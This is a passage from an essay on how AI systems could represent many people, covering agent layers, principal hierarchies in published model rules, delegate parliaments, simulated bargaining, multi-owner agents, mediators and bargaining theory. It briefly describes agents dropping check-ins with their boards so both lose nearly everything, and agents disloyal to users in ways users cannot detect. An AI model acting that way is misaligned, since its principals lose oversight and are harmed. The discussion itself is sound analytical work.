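This design needs very little agreement. People who disagree about how to weigh harm to children's lungs against cheaper deliveries mostly agree that nobody should release a pathogen. A parliament can debate such prohibitions one at a time and repeal those that work badly, without ranking every possible outcome.

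The middle layer depends on competition between agents, which Krier expects to keep them loyal. People stay on a social network because their friends are there, but he thinks this effect is much weaker for agents. Still, an agent that has spent years learning its user's preferences may be hard to leave unless she can take what it has learned with her. She also has no reason to switch if she can't tell that her agent is disloyal. Krier admits that there is no settled way to show that an agent is aligned with its user, and he calls this the hardest part in practice.

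Krier would have the state guarantee access to an agent, much as it provides public defenders. It could issue vouchers, like those Sweden uses for schools, that pay for help with voting or healthcare but not with a dispute over parking. But officials would then decide which uses are essential, which is the kind of central planning Krier wants to avoid. He therefore suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of computing to use as they like, with extra support for a few legal and democratic purposes.

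AI companies already publish rules about whose instructions their assistants should follow. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above a developer's instructions, and a developer's instructions above a user's. Krier puts businesses that build on the models in the same layer as the companies that make them, whereas these rules treat the two separately. If the delivery firm offered residents an assistant for complaints about its trucks, the firm's instructions would normally come before the residents'. Anthropic's constitution does not let a business turn Claude against its users' basic interests, but this is a lower standard than acting as their advocate.

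Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. The mother's agent could ask for high compensation for the fumes, but it could not falsely claim that she had a second child with asthma. If every agent on the street followed such a rule, the firm could believe more of what the residents' agents told it. The mother could still exaggerate to her own agent, which might repeat the exaggeration in good faith.

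The main objection to nested layers is that they limit each agent separately, while the damage may come from what the agents do together. In the game between two boards, each agent dropped its check-ins and both boards lost almost everything, though neither agent broke a law or disobeyed its board. Legislators could require check-ins, but they would first have to notice the problem, and two firms in different countries have no common legislature.

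### A parliament of delegates

People could instead have separate advocates inside a single system. Bostrom meant his parliament of moral views for one person unsure which view is right, but Arbital applies it to humanity. Each person would have a delegate, a model of her extrapolated volition, and the delegates would decide what the AI should do. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, assumes they would vote only once, on which successor AI to build. If they voted on each question separately, the system's preferences might form a cycle, as the three residents' votes did.

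A parliament is attractive because its delegates can trade influence, which lets strong preferences count for more than they would under majority voting. An animal-rights activist's delegate could give way on most questions in return for a ban on cruelty to animals. Arbital argues that few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that cared strongly should be able to prevent it.

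A minority can trade only if the majority needs something from it. Suppose 51% of people would mildly enjoy seeing the AI hurt the other 49%. Under simple majority rule, the 51% can get this without giving anything up. Bostrom therefore had the delegates bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the delegates, even though the system would actually count the votes. The majority's delegates then have to consider a 49% chance of losing everything, so they drop a plan that matters little to their side. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* lists the exact negotiating mechanism among its open questions.

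The lottery protects minorities, but it also rewards people for wanting to hurt others. Cederborg raised this objection, and Yudkowsky explains it with an example in which 1% of people could take everything by wanting hell for everyone else. Their power grows with the harm they want to do. Suppose each of the other 99% would value getting their own way at 1, getting nothing at 0, and the outcome the 1% want at −H. The lottery is then worth 0.99 − 0.01H to each person in the 99%.

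| Harm the 1% want to do (H) | Value of the lottery to everyone else |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | −9.01 |

If the 1% want everything for themselves but don't want to hurt anyone, the others need to concede almost nothing. If H is 50, the others would give up about half of what they could have had. If H is 1,000, they would vote for their own punishment, provided it was milder than the one they feared. The delegates of the 1% are not bluffing, because they faithfully represent what their principals want.

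Removing the lottery would bring back the problem of the 51% majority. As Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a narrow majority in ordinary politics risks civil war if it persecutes everyone else. A majority backed by an all-powerful AI would not face that risk.

Another proposal is to keep the lottery but allow delegates to vote only for Pareto improvements, which make someone better off and nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that among billions of people, whatever the AI does will make somebody worse off, even if it does nothing. This goes too far if the comparison is with a world in which the AI does nothing, since doing nothing then makes nobody worse off. But anyone who hates to see his neighbours prosper could still veto every improvement in their lives.

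One reader who commented on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggested excluding fanatics altogether, and guessed that nobody else would still want eternal torture for others after enough reflection. He conceded that each exclusion makes it harder for people to agree on a common goal for the AI, but thought fanatics were unpopular enough for this one to be safe. Cederborg answered that in any population, the parliament gives the largest advantage to whoever most wants to hurt others, so excluding religious fanatics would pass that advantage to sadists.

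The same commenter argued that true fanatics are rare. If only one person in a million were a fanatic, H would have to be about a million before the others gave up everything. Cederborg thinks a superintelligence could imagine outcomes that bad. The rarity of fanatics is more reassuring to someone who believes there is a limit to how bad a life can be.

Cederborg proposes ignoring other people's preferences about a person unless they express concern for her well-being or she would approve of counting them. A fanatic's wish to see her suffer would then not count, and he could not use it to bargain. The remedy also gives everyone some protected influence over how the AI treats them, which Cederborg argues a system that follows the group cannot do. But it is often unclear which preferences are about a person. The customers who want faster parcels aren't thinking about the child on the street,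 though their preference affects her health. And a violent man could keep his victims' wish to have him locked up from counting by refusing to approve of it.

### Simulated agreement

A system could also work out what people would agree to without asking them to negotiate. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, the view that people with different values should follow the agreement they would reach under fair conditions. Each party must expect to do better under the agreement than with its best alternative. Ideally, everyone affected would meet and bargain, but this is usually too slow and expensive. They argue that an AI system should therefore approximate the agreement, and work harder on a decision when a more accurate answer is worth the extra effort.

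The system can bring real people together to negotiate, as in a citizens' assembly on traffic. It can also simulate their bargaining, for example by using a model to predict what the mother and the firm would agree about tomorrow's delivery. Or it can reuse the result of an earlier bargain, such as a ban on trucks during school hours. The bargain may cover a single case, fix the weight each person's welfare should get in many cases, or produce a general rule. Levine and colleagues showed in an experiment that prompts could steer a model between following rules and simulating a bargain.

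They suggest scoring an agreement by multiplying everyone's gains, as in Nash's bargaining solution, and subtracting the cost of finding the agreement. In the earlier table, the school-hours deal gained the household and the firm £0.25 each, so the product is 0.0625. The full detour with a £5 payment gained them £1 each, so the product is 1. Suppose a stored rule would produce the school-hours deal at no cost, while a simulation would find the detour at a cost of £0.50. The simulation scores 0.50 and the rule 0.0625, so the system should run the simulation. If the simulation cost £1.50, the system should follow the rule.

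The result of this calculation depends on the unit of currency, which should not affect a choice between two methods. In pence, the gains are 25 or 100 each, the products are 625 and 10,000, and the more expensive simulation costs 150. The simulation now scores 9,850 against 625 for the rule, so the system should run it after all. The formula needs an exchange rate between people's gains and the cost of computing, and somebody has to set it. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way of stating the problem, and the rest of their proposal does not depend on it.

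Simulated agreement has two advantages over many separate agents. Bluffing cannot make the talks collapse, and a household that can only afford a cheap agent is represented as well as a firm that can afford an expensive one. Simulated agreement is also safer than the parliament with a lottery. Levine and colleagues measure gains from what each party would get without cooperating, so a sadist gains bargaining power only from harm he could actually do. In a country with working police, that is usually far less than a dictator could do.

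The people being simulated have not actually agreed to anything. The simulated mother may accept £5 when the real mother would have refused, and the real mother may not find out until the truck is outside her house. For people who think representation requires consent, a good prediction of consent is not enough. Levine and colleagues partly accept this, since they say real bargaining is especially important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. Many of the decisions people would most want a say in fit that description.

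### One agent with several principals

A family could own one household robot together, and two countries could build one powerful AI together instead of racing to build two. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what instructions the owners should give such an agent to get a Pareto-optimal result. Critch hoped that better terms for sharing would make an arms race less likely. The paper proves that Harsanyi's sum, which has fixed weights, is no longer the right rule when the owners have different beliefs. Russell's example of the cinema and the beach is based on this result.

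In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. They don't care about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 90% of 30, or 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

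A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. It splits the cake if Alice has between one third and two thirds of the weight, gives her everything if she has more, and gives Bob everything if she has less.

The bet improves on this because the owners judge the robot's instructions in advance, each using their own probabilities. Suppose two owners, A and B, are deciding what their agent should do in different weather. The more likely A thinks rain is, the more A cares what the agent will do when it rains. Critch and Russell show that a Pareto-optimal agent maximises a weighted sum of what each owner expects by their own beliefs. When it rains, the agent must therefore choose the action that maximises

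w₁P₁(rain)U₁ + w₂P₂(rain)U₂

where w₁ is A's starting weight, P₁(rain) is the probability that A gave to rain, and U₁ is the utility A would expect from the action now that it has rained. The other three terms are the same quantities for B.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A puts the chance of rain at 80% while B puts it at 40%. If it rains, their weights become 0.8 and 0.4, or 2 to 1 in A's favour, and if it stays dry, they become 0.2 and 0.6, or 3 to 1 in B's favour. If both had given rain the same probability, the weights would not have changed relative to each other, and the agent would follow Harsanyi's rule.

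These shifts multiply over time. If A and B repeat their forecasts every day, A's weight relative to B's doubles on each rainy day and falls by two thirds on each dry one. After 100 days, 60 of them rainy, B has more than ten times A's weight, although both forecasts were 20 percentage points from the true rate. An owner who revised the forecast based on experience would lose less.

Unless the agent shifts its priorities in this way, both owners would have liked to make some further bet at the start. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, therefore stresses that the shift requires no extra assumption about who deserves more. The method resembles the usual way of updating beliefs on evidence, but the agent comes to serve the better forecaster's wishes more, as well as to trust her predictions. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for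 Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behaviour in a simple environment.

People probably wouldn't accept the result later. A and B agree to the arrangement because each expects to win. After a run of dry days, A owns half of an agent that mostly works for B, and may well object that being right about the weather doesn't entitle B to more of everything. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled.

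People do pay up after losing a bet, especially when the stakes are modest and a court can make them. But a country that had lost most of its influence over a shared military AI would have a strong reason to sabotage the AI or build its own, and its younger citizens could say that they never made the bet. Guaranteeing each principal a minimum weight in the AI's decisions would reduce this danger. The principals would give up some of what they hoped to gain at the outset in exchange for an agreement the loser was more likely to keep.

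Critch lists other gaps. An agent that serves only one of the two principals is also Pareto-optimal, so the principals still have to bargain over the starting weights. Both then have a reason to exaggerate how well they could do without a deal, and perhaps to misreport their beliefs. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, she should want to learn it before she bets against him, and Critch suggests that she might accept a smaller weight in return for the information.

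### Mediators

People could also keep separate agents and add a neutral party to steer them away from bad outcomes. Hadfield and Koh describe one such outcome, in which each principal gains individually by choosing a tougher agent, but all of them lose when everyone does so. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) proposes a mediator that influences which agents people choose but takes no part in the talks between them.

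In one of their examples, two parties negotiate a contract through agents. Each first chooses between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one, and the second party can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which helps it get a larger share. Each party does best with the cheap model whatever the other does, and the second also does best with the tool. They end up with 3.90 each, whereas with two strong models and no tool they would have had 3.91 and 4.23.

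A mediator that bans the tool does not bring about this better result, because both parties still choose the cheap model, but it does raise their total gain from 7.80 to 8.47. Madmon and Tennenholtz count this as an improvement, which it is by total gain. The first party's gain rises from 3.90 to 4.62, while the second's falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so the second would have a reason to refuse the mediator unless the first compensated it.

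Other interventions leave people free to choose. Suppose one party wants its agent to negotiate in ordinary language and the other prefers a structured format. Each party gets 5 if both use the format it prefers, 3 if both use the other format, and −2 if they choose differently. The mediator can promise to pay 8 to a party that chooses ordinary language when the other does not. Both then do best by choosing ordinary language, so the mediator never has to pay. This outcome favours the first party. It would be fairer for the mediator to toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it, and each gets 4 on average.

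Madmon and Tennenholtz also use data from bargaining games between 13 language models. If each side picks the model that serves it best, the first side ends up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raises their combined gain by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models and giving vouchers to sides that follow the advice raises it by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original gain.

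The restriction works only because the mediator also excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model remains available, both sides may choose it and do worse than with no mediator. A mediator therefore needs good information about how the agents will perform against one another, and these models are already old.

A mediator is useful because it can change a bad outcome without knowing everyone's values in detail or taking over their decisions. But it is hard to keep neutral. A platform that restricts its customers to one company's models may be serving that company. Even an honest mediator must choose whether to maximise the total gain, the product of the gains or their equality, and these can favour different parties. Madmon and Tennenholtz reply that mediators should explain their reasons, and that designers could require every intervention to leave each party at least as well off, a requirement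 their ban on the tool would not meet. They also accept that markets sometimes correct themselves and that intervention can do harm, so they want ways to tell when a mediator is needed.

### Agents for communities

An agent could also represent a group that already makes some decisions together. Critch and Russell imagine an office assistant that a team controls, and a security system that several companies or countries share. Krier suggests that when very many agents are involved, higher-level agents could speak for a neighbourhood or a city. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has proposed AI systems that each look after a particular community, and compares them with kami, the local spirits of Shinto.

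Such an agent could protect things that no household could sell or defend alone. On the street with the truck, each personal agent sets a price for its own household's air. An agent for the whole street could also bargain for a safe place for children to play. The firm would deal with one agent instead of dozens. Members could meet to question the agent and change its instructions, which is much harder with a system that serves eight billion people.

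But the street's agent still has to combine the wishes of Ana, Ben and Cem, who disagree about the truck. If it follows the majority, a resident who is always outvoted may be worse off than she would be with her own agent. She could also keep a personal agent to bargain with the street's, but that would lose some of the benefit of having fewer negotiators.

Somebody also has to decide where the community ends. An agent that represents one street has no more reason to consider the next street than the mother's agent does. A district agent could represent both streets, but it would still leave out the next district. As the community grows, its agent leaves out fewer of the people it affects, but the members agree on less, and the agent becomes more like a shared AI.

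## Whose interests a bargain counts, and how heavily

Even if every agent is loyal and skilled, and every deal that would help its parties goes through, the bargains may still give one person's interests far more weight than another's, and some people's interests no weight at all. Bargaining theory can be used to calculate these weights and compare them with the ones a shared AI would use.

### Nash's solution

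In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash imagined two highly rational people who bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. Neither can affect the other's welfare without consent, which excludes harms imposed without agreement, such as fumes from a truck. Nash then set four conditions for a solution. It must be Pareto-optimal. Changing the units of one person's utility must not change the deal. If the two are in exactly the same position, they must gain equally. And if they would choose a particular deal, they must still choose it when other options are removed.

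Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It picks the deal that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ is the first person's utility from the deal, d₁ is the same person's utility if there is no deal, and u₂ and d₂ are the second person's.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack swap belongings without using money. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. The units are arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better than Jack. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double every product, and the same swap would still have the highest one. Choosing the swap with the highest product therefore avoids the comparisons between people that a shared AI needs.

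The condition about shorter lists is the most disputed. Suppose two partners can earn 75 each, or one can take 100 and leave the other nothing, and they can draw lots between these options. Nash's rule gives them 75 each. A new product then lets the first earn 100 while the second earns 70. Nash's rule switches to this option because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. The second partner loses 5, even though the most she could earn, for any given amount the first partner earns, is at least as high as before.

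In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four conditions leads to a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most that party could gain. Under this rule, the partners would get about 77 each by drawing lots, so both would benefit from the new product.

### The well and the pump

Two neighbours, A and B, can draw water from a well if A lends her pump and B lends his pipes. Each gets utility equal to 10 times the square root of their share of the water, so the first litres matter most. Half the water is worth 7.1 and all of it is worth 10. If both get nothing without a deal, Nash's rule splits the water equally.

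Then A finds a small spring on her land. She could use her pump there instead and get utility 5, as much as she would get from a quarter of the well's water. Nash's rule now maximises

(10√x − 5) × 10√(1 − x)

where x is A's share. An equal split gives a product of 14.6. The product peaks at 18.5, when A gets about 71% of the water. A's utility is then about 8.4 and B's is 5.4. Neither of them needs more or less water than before, and A never uses the spring. She gets more because she can now afford to refuse.

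Other rules don't remove this advantage. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives A 68%. Giving both neighbours the same gain over their fallbacks, which sounds fairest, gives her 83%, because her fallback is worth 5 and B's is worth nothing.

Nash's rule can also work against people in need. Suppose there is no spring, and B's utility is 10 times his share instead of 10 times its square root. B then values each extra litre equally, while A cares most about not going without. Nash's rule gives A only a third of the water.

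### Bargains as weighted sums

By Harsanyi's theorem, a consistent shared AI ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of utilities. The bargain that gives A 71% of the water maximises such a sum if A's utility has a weight of about 1.57 and B's has a weight of 1. The bargain then scores 18.6, while an equal split scores 18.2. A shared AI with these weights would therefore divide the water as the two agents do.

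A step in Nash's proof explains the number. It rescales each person's gains by dividing them by what that person gains from the bargain, which is 3.43 for A and 5.38 for B. The bargain then gives each of them 1, for a total of 2. No other outcome can have a higher total, because moving slightly towards it would raise the product above 1, and the bargain already has the largest product. The bargain therefore maximises the sum of the rescaled gains, which amounts to weighting each person by one divided by their gain from the bargain. The person who gains less gets more weight, so A's weight is 5.38/3.43, or 1.57, times B's.

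The same is true of any Pareto-optimal bargain if the feasible set is convex, meaning that whenever two outcomes are possible, so is everything on the straight line between them. On a graph with A's utility on one axis and B's on the other, no feasible point is better for both than a Pareto-optimal bargain. Convexity then lets us draw a straight line through the bargain with the feasible set on one side and every point that is better for both on the other. The slope of this line gives the weights, one of which may be zero.

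If the set of possible outcomes isn't convex, a Pareto-optimal outcome may not maximize any weighted sum of the parties' payoffs. Suppose the only possible outcomes are 10 for A and nothing for B, nothing for A and 10 for B, or 4 each. The last is Pareto-optimal, but no weights make it the best, because giving 10 to a party with at least half the weight produces a higher weighted sum. If the parties can toss a coin between the first two outcomes, they expect 5 each, and 4 each is no longer Pareto-optimal. Economists usually assume that people can draw lots in this way, which makes the set of expected payoffs convex.

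Saying that A counts 1.57 times as much as B also assumes that their utilities are on a common scale. That assumption holds in this example because both neighbours have the same needs. For real people, the ratio would be as hard to measure as the utilities.

Separate bargains can each imply a different set of weights. Suppose A and B also share an orchard on identical terms, except that B has the fallback worth 5. If they bargain over the well and the orchard separately, each gets 8.4 from one and 5.4 from the other, or 13.8 in all. If they bargain over both together, their fallbacks are equal, so they split everything equally and get 14.1 each. Bargaining separately therefore leaves both worse off, even though each deal is Pareto-optimal on its own. A shared AI with one set of weights would avoid this loss, and so would agents that negotiated the two deals together.

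The two designs can therefore produce the same outcomes, but they differ in what determines the weight each person's interests get. Someone has to choose the weights for a shared AI, while in a bargain they depend on who can walk away, which depends on property, wealth and the law. Krier leaves it to politics to choose who starts with which rights, but that choice also indirectly sets the weights.

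### Money and equal votes

When people bargain with money, their interests count according to what they would pay, and a pound usually matters less to the rich. Suppose a woman wants to hold a loud party that is worth £50 to her. Each of her ten neighbours would pay £4 to prevent it, or £40 in all. If she has the right to make noise, the party goes ahead, because the neighbours would not pay enough to stop it. But if she earns ten times as much as each neighbour, and a pound matters ten times as much to them, their £40 represents eight times as much welfare as her £50.

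The neighbours do better if they have a right to quiet. The host might pay them £4.50 each so that the party can go ahead, and everyone would gain. A shared AI with equal weights would also choose this over a ban, provided it could order the payment. Nash adds that when each pound has roughly constant value to each bargainer, both make the same profit in money, which helps the poorer one more. Bargaining with money can therefore give weight to the poor, as long as they start with rights worth paying for.

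Equal votes remove the effect of income, but they also ignore how much people care. The neighbours would ban the party by ten votes to one, and nobody would get the £4.50. The result is worse if a resident needs a noisy generator at night to run a ventilator and her ten neighbours slightly prefer silence, because they would also outvote her ten to one. In a bargain, she could pay them to accept the noise if she had the money.

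With Krier's equal votes on community matters, the old rule would also serve as a fallback, because it stays in force until a majority changes it. A resident who likes the old rule can refuse every compromise without losing anything if the others can't agree on a replacement.

### People without agents

A third neighbour, C, needs as much water as the other two but has no pump, pipes or agent. The others can draw the water without her, so the bargain gives her interests zero weight and she gets none. A shared AI that weighted all three equally would give each of them a third of the water.

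| Who decides | A's share | B's share | C's share | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, before A finds the spring | 50% | 50% | 0% | 14.1 |
| A and B, after A finds the spring | 71% | 29% | 0% | 13.8 |
| All three, if each can block the deal | 59% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 16.7 |
| A shared AI with equal weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 17.3 |

An agent alone would not change C's share, because she has nothing that A and B need. The third row applies only if the law also lets her block the deal. Krier's proposed right to an agent would do little for someone with no right to refuse, though it would help people who have something to bargain with but cannot afford good representation.

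Young children usually depend on their parents' agents. That works for the child on the truck's street, but another parent might accept £7 a day, paid to the parent, for fumes that harm their child. Courts already appoint guardians for some children whose interests conflict with their parents', and an AI agent could do similar work for every child at low cost. Somebody would still have to instruct the agent and decide when to replace it. A six-year-old can't, and the agent may need to oppose the parents.

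Future people can't instruct an agent, and often nobody knows who they will be. When homeowners block a new building, the losers include the people who would have lived there. Krier, quoting the journalist Janan Ganesh, calls such losers an "unconscious blob of people". He suggests that agents could speak for them and that a coalition that blocks a project should reimburse their loss. This could work for renters looking for a flat today, but a family that would have moved in ten years later has no agent to receive the payment.

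Some governments have appointed officials to speak for future generations. A 2015 law in Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot veto their decisions. An AI agent that represented future generations and had a veto would have much more influence, and its designers would have to decide how much. The agent would outvote everyone alive if it cast one vote for every person who might live in the next thousand years, but would have almost no influence if it cast only one vote in total.

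Animals are even harder to represent. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can do none of these things, and people kill some 200 million of them a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the problem to grow as people design digital minds. Someone could design a mind to enjoy servitude and never complain, even though the servitude might still be bad for it. If a loyal agent asked this mind what it wanted, the agent would report no problem.

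People who care about animals can bargain for them. If better housing costs a farmer 50p per hen and a neighbour will pay 60p, both gain from a deal and so do the hens. How much the hens' interests count depends on how much the neighbour cares and can pay. Appointing an agent for the hens with the power to forbid farming would give them far more weight. Hardly anyone would agree to such an agent in a bargain, so it would have to be appointed through politics.

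A shared AI counts the interests of animals and future people only if its designers include them. Coherent extrapolated volition counts them only through the wishes of living humans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that all relevant stakeholders negotiate the standards for each AI system, which raises a similar difficulty because some of those stakeholders may be unable to negotiate.

### Firms as principals

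An AI agent that represents a firm differs from one that represents a person because a firm has no welfare of its own. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call firms "fictional entities created by corporate law". When the delivery firm saves £4 by avoiding a detour, the money may go to shareholders, drivers, managers or customers. The firm's agent usually takes instructions from managers, who are supposed to act for the firm and its owners.

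A shared AI can easily count a firm's owners twice. Suppose sending a truck on a detour to avoid a household's street would cost the firm £4 and be worth £6 to the household. If the AI records the £4 as a loss for the firm and again as a loss for its shareholders, it compares £8 with £6 and leaves the truck on the street, even though the only loss is the shareholders' £4. The AI should trace the firm's loss to the people who bear it and count it once.

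When a bargaining rule gives each party an equal share, someone who owns a company counts twice if the company is also a party. Suppose A and B are dividing £90 and would take £45 each. If A's company becomes a third party that must agree, an equal split gives A, B and the company £30 each, so A ends up with £60. B could then set up a company too, which would bring each owner's total back to £45 until A set up another. Skilled agents would recognise a shell company, but a voting system that gave one vote to every registered agent would still count it. In the City of London, firms already appoint voters for local elections, in numbers that depend on how many people work for them, and some of those voters also vote where they live.

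A firm can also press for something that nobody wants. Suppose a company has 1,000 equal shareholders who all live near its factory. A filter would cost £10,000, or £10 each, and cleaner air is worth £15 to each of them, so they would all choose the filter. But a corporate agent instructed to maximise profit will refuse to buy one, and it will bargain against the shareholders' personal agents when they ask for cleaner air. The shareholders could vote to change the instructions, but in a large company they may not know that they agree, particularly if they own their shares through pension funds.

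Some firms might eventually have no people behind them. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make AI agents accountable for their contracts. The law could require each agent to have a registered person or organisation that answers for it, or it could treat the agent as a legal person with assets that a court can seize. The second option gives creditors something to claim, but it creates a party that could bargain for its own wealth with no human beneficiary.

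Hadfield and Koh also describe a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves faster than others, and buyers can't always tell which ones. In every stable outcome, the faster-copying machines take over and human consumption falls to zero, even though prices and trade continue. This resembles Critch's production web, but here the cause is hidden differences between machines. Counting only effects on people, and on any other beings whose welfare matters, would avoid treating the machines' purchases as a benefit.

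### Whether a fair bargain is just

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that justice consists in a fair bargain between rational people. On this view, A's larger share of the water needs no correction, and an impartial planner has no better standard to offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* places Gauthier among the contractarians, followers of Thomas Hobbes who try to derive morality from self-interest. They want rules that even someone with no moral feelings has reason to accept. In their view, a rule is justified because everyone would agree to it for reasons of their own, whether or not those reasons are good by some outside standard.

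In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier proposed a bargaining rule that works like Kalai and Smorodinsky's when there are two parties. He also held that people may not count as part of their fallback anything they gain by making others worse off. A may count the spring, since using it hurts nobody, but she may not count a threat to smash B's pipes. Under these rules A's fair share is 68%.

Bargaining explains why people would keep to a deal. Suppose five neighbours share the well and a planner gives each of them a fifth. A gets a utility of 4.5 and would do better to take her pump to the spring, which would leave the others with no water. The planner would have to force her to stay or offer her more. A bargain avoids this problem because everyone who has to cooperate gains from it.

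A contract designed for selfish people is safe even when some of the parties really are selfish. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people who trust one another would find such a contract wasteful and silly. An agent that bargained for every litre would represent A badly if she would happily have shared the water with B.

John Rawls thought fair terms must not depend on who can hold out longest. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes his demand that a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time" in any society. He rejected shares based on threat advantage, political power, wealth or native endowments. Gauthier's limit on fallbacks removes A's threat to the pipes but leaves her the pump and the spring, which she may have inherited.

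Rawls would have the parties choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. Harsanyi similarly had each person assume an equal chance of being anyone. If A, B and C don't know which of them will own the pump or lack an agent, they have no reason to favour the owner, so both approaches lead to equal thirds.

Harsanyi's equal-weight sum and maximin give different results when people's needs differ. Suppose C, perhaps because of an illness, gets only half as much utility as A or B from any amount of water. Harsanyi's sum gives A and B 44% each and C 11%, because the same amount of water does more good for A and B. Maximin, which makes the lowest utility as high as possible, gives C 67% and the others 17% each. Rawls applied his principle to goods such as income and wealth, so he need not accept this use of it. But someone who rejects bargaining power as a basis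 for justice still has to choose between very different planners.

Contractarians can reply that real people are not behind a veil. A knows that she owns the pump, and may ask why she should follow a choice she would have made only in ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a general problem for such theories, because the imagined parties' reasons matter to real people only if real people can share them. If the imagined parties know too little about themselves, their agreement may give people with religions, families and property no reason to follow it.

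But Gauthier's theory excludes C because she has nothing to contribute, so the others gain nothing by including her. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. His argument therefore explains well why A and B should honour their deal, but it gives little support to the claim that such deals represent humanity.

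### Trade between different values

People also disagree about what is good, and agents could bargain over that too. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives the example of a dispute between people who want to end the suffering of wild animals and people who want to preserve nature. If they fight for control with equal chances of winning, each side can expect 50% of what it wants. They could instead remove the suffering animals that matter least to the conservationists, such as some of the insects, and keep examples of everything. Each side might then be sure of getting 60%.

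MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much such deals could achieve in a future with far greater resources. They assume that a minority of people, perhaps as few as one in a million, come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. Suppose one group would be satisfied with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the first group took our galaxy and the second took all the others, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Some goods can also serve two views at once. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could create a society whose members have both.

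Superintelligent agents could find many more of these trades and make contracts that nobody could break. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much smaller gains from trade between groups that always want more resources and each want to use them in one particular way. If two such groups each hold half of all the galaxies, neither has anything to offer the other, and each gets half of what it wants. A group that starts with a millionth of the resources would end with about a millionth.

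Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. In one example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have less to gain from a deal with each other than either has from a deal with Claudia, because no single act worships both gods.

The amount that trade can secure therefore depends partly on how many people hold these demanding views, and how many of them are altruists. One rough guess is that if 1 person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists would make up about 10 in 1,000 of those whose demands keep growing with resources. The timing of the bargaining also matters, because someone who is poor today may be satisfied with ordinary comforts but may want more of everything that is left once they are very rich.

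The arguments in the Forethought essay raised MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it might be to between 5% and 10%. The essay still treats it as far from certain that trade will produce a very good future. Power may end up with so few people that none of them holds the correct view. A majority may ban things that matter little to it but a lot to a minority. Threats could also destroy much of the value, since on many moral views bad outcomes weigh more than good ones. The essay warns that a process for giving everyone what they want may be poor at combining their best guesses about what is right, because a bargain treats a moral view as a demand to satisfy, even when the person who holds it would rather know if it is mistaken.

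Forethought's finm argues in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) that some deals are possible only before people know how strong their position will be. The paper concerns the period after AI systems match people at most tasks. Insurance works this way, since nobody can insure a house that has already burned down. Suppose A and B know that one of them will find a spring, and each is equally likely to find it. If they bargain after it is found, each has an expected utility of 6.9. If they agree today to split the water equally whoever finds it, each gets 7.1. Both expect to gain by agreeing now, although whoever finds the spring will regret the deal.

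## Whether agreements can be reached among millions of parties

The neighbours who shared the well knew each other's needs exactly, but most people who bargain don't. Without that knowledge, a deal that would help everyone can fail even if negotiating takes no time or money. Krier blames high transaction costs for quarrels over leaf blowers and factory emissions, and for his own unwillingness to help fund a local park. Easier bargaining would do a lot to settle the leaf blower quarrels but much less to get the park funded.

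### What agents can make cheaper

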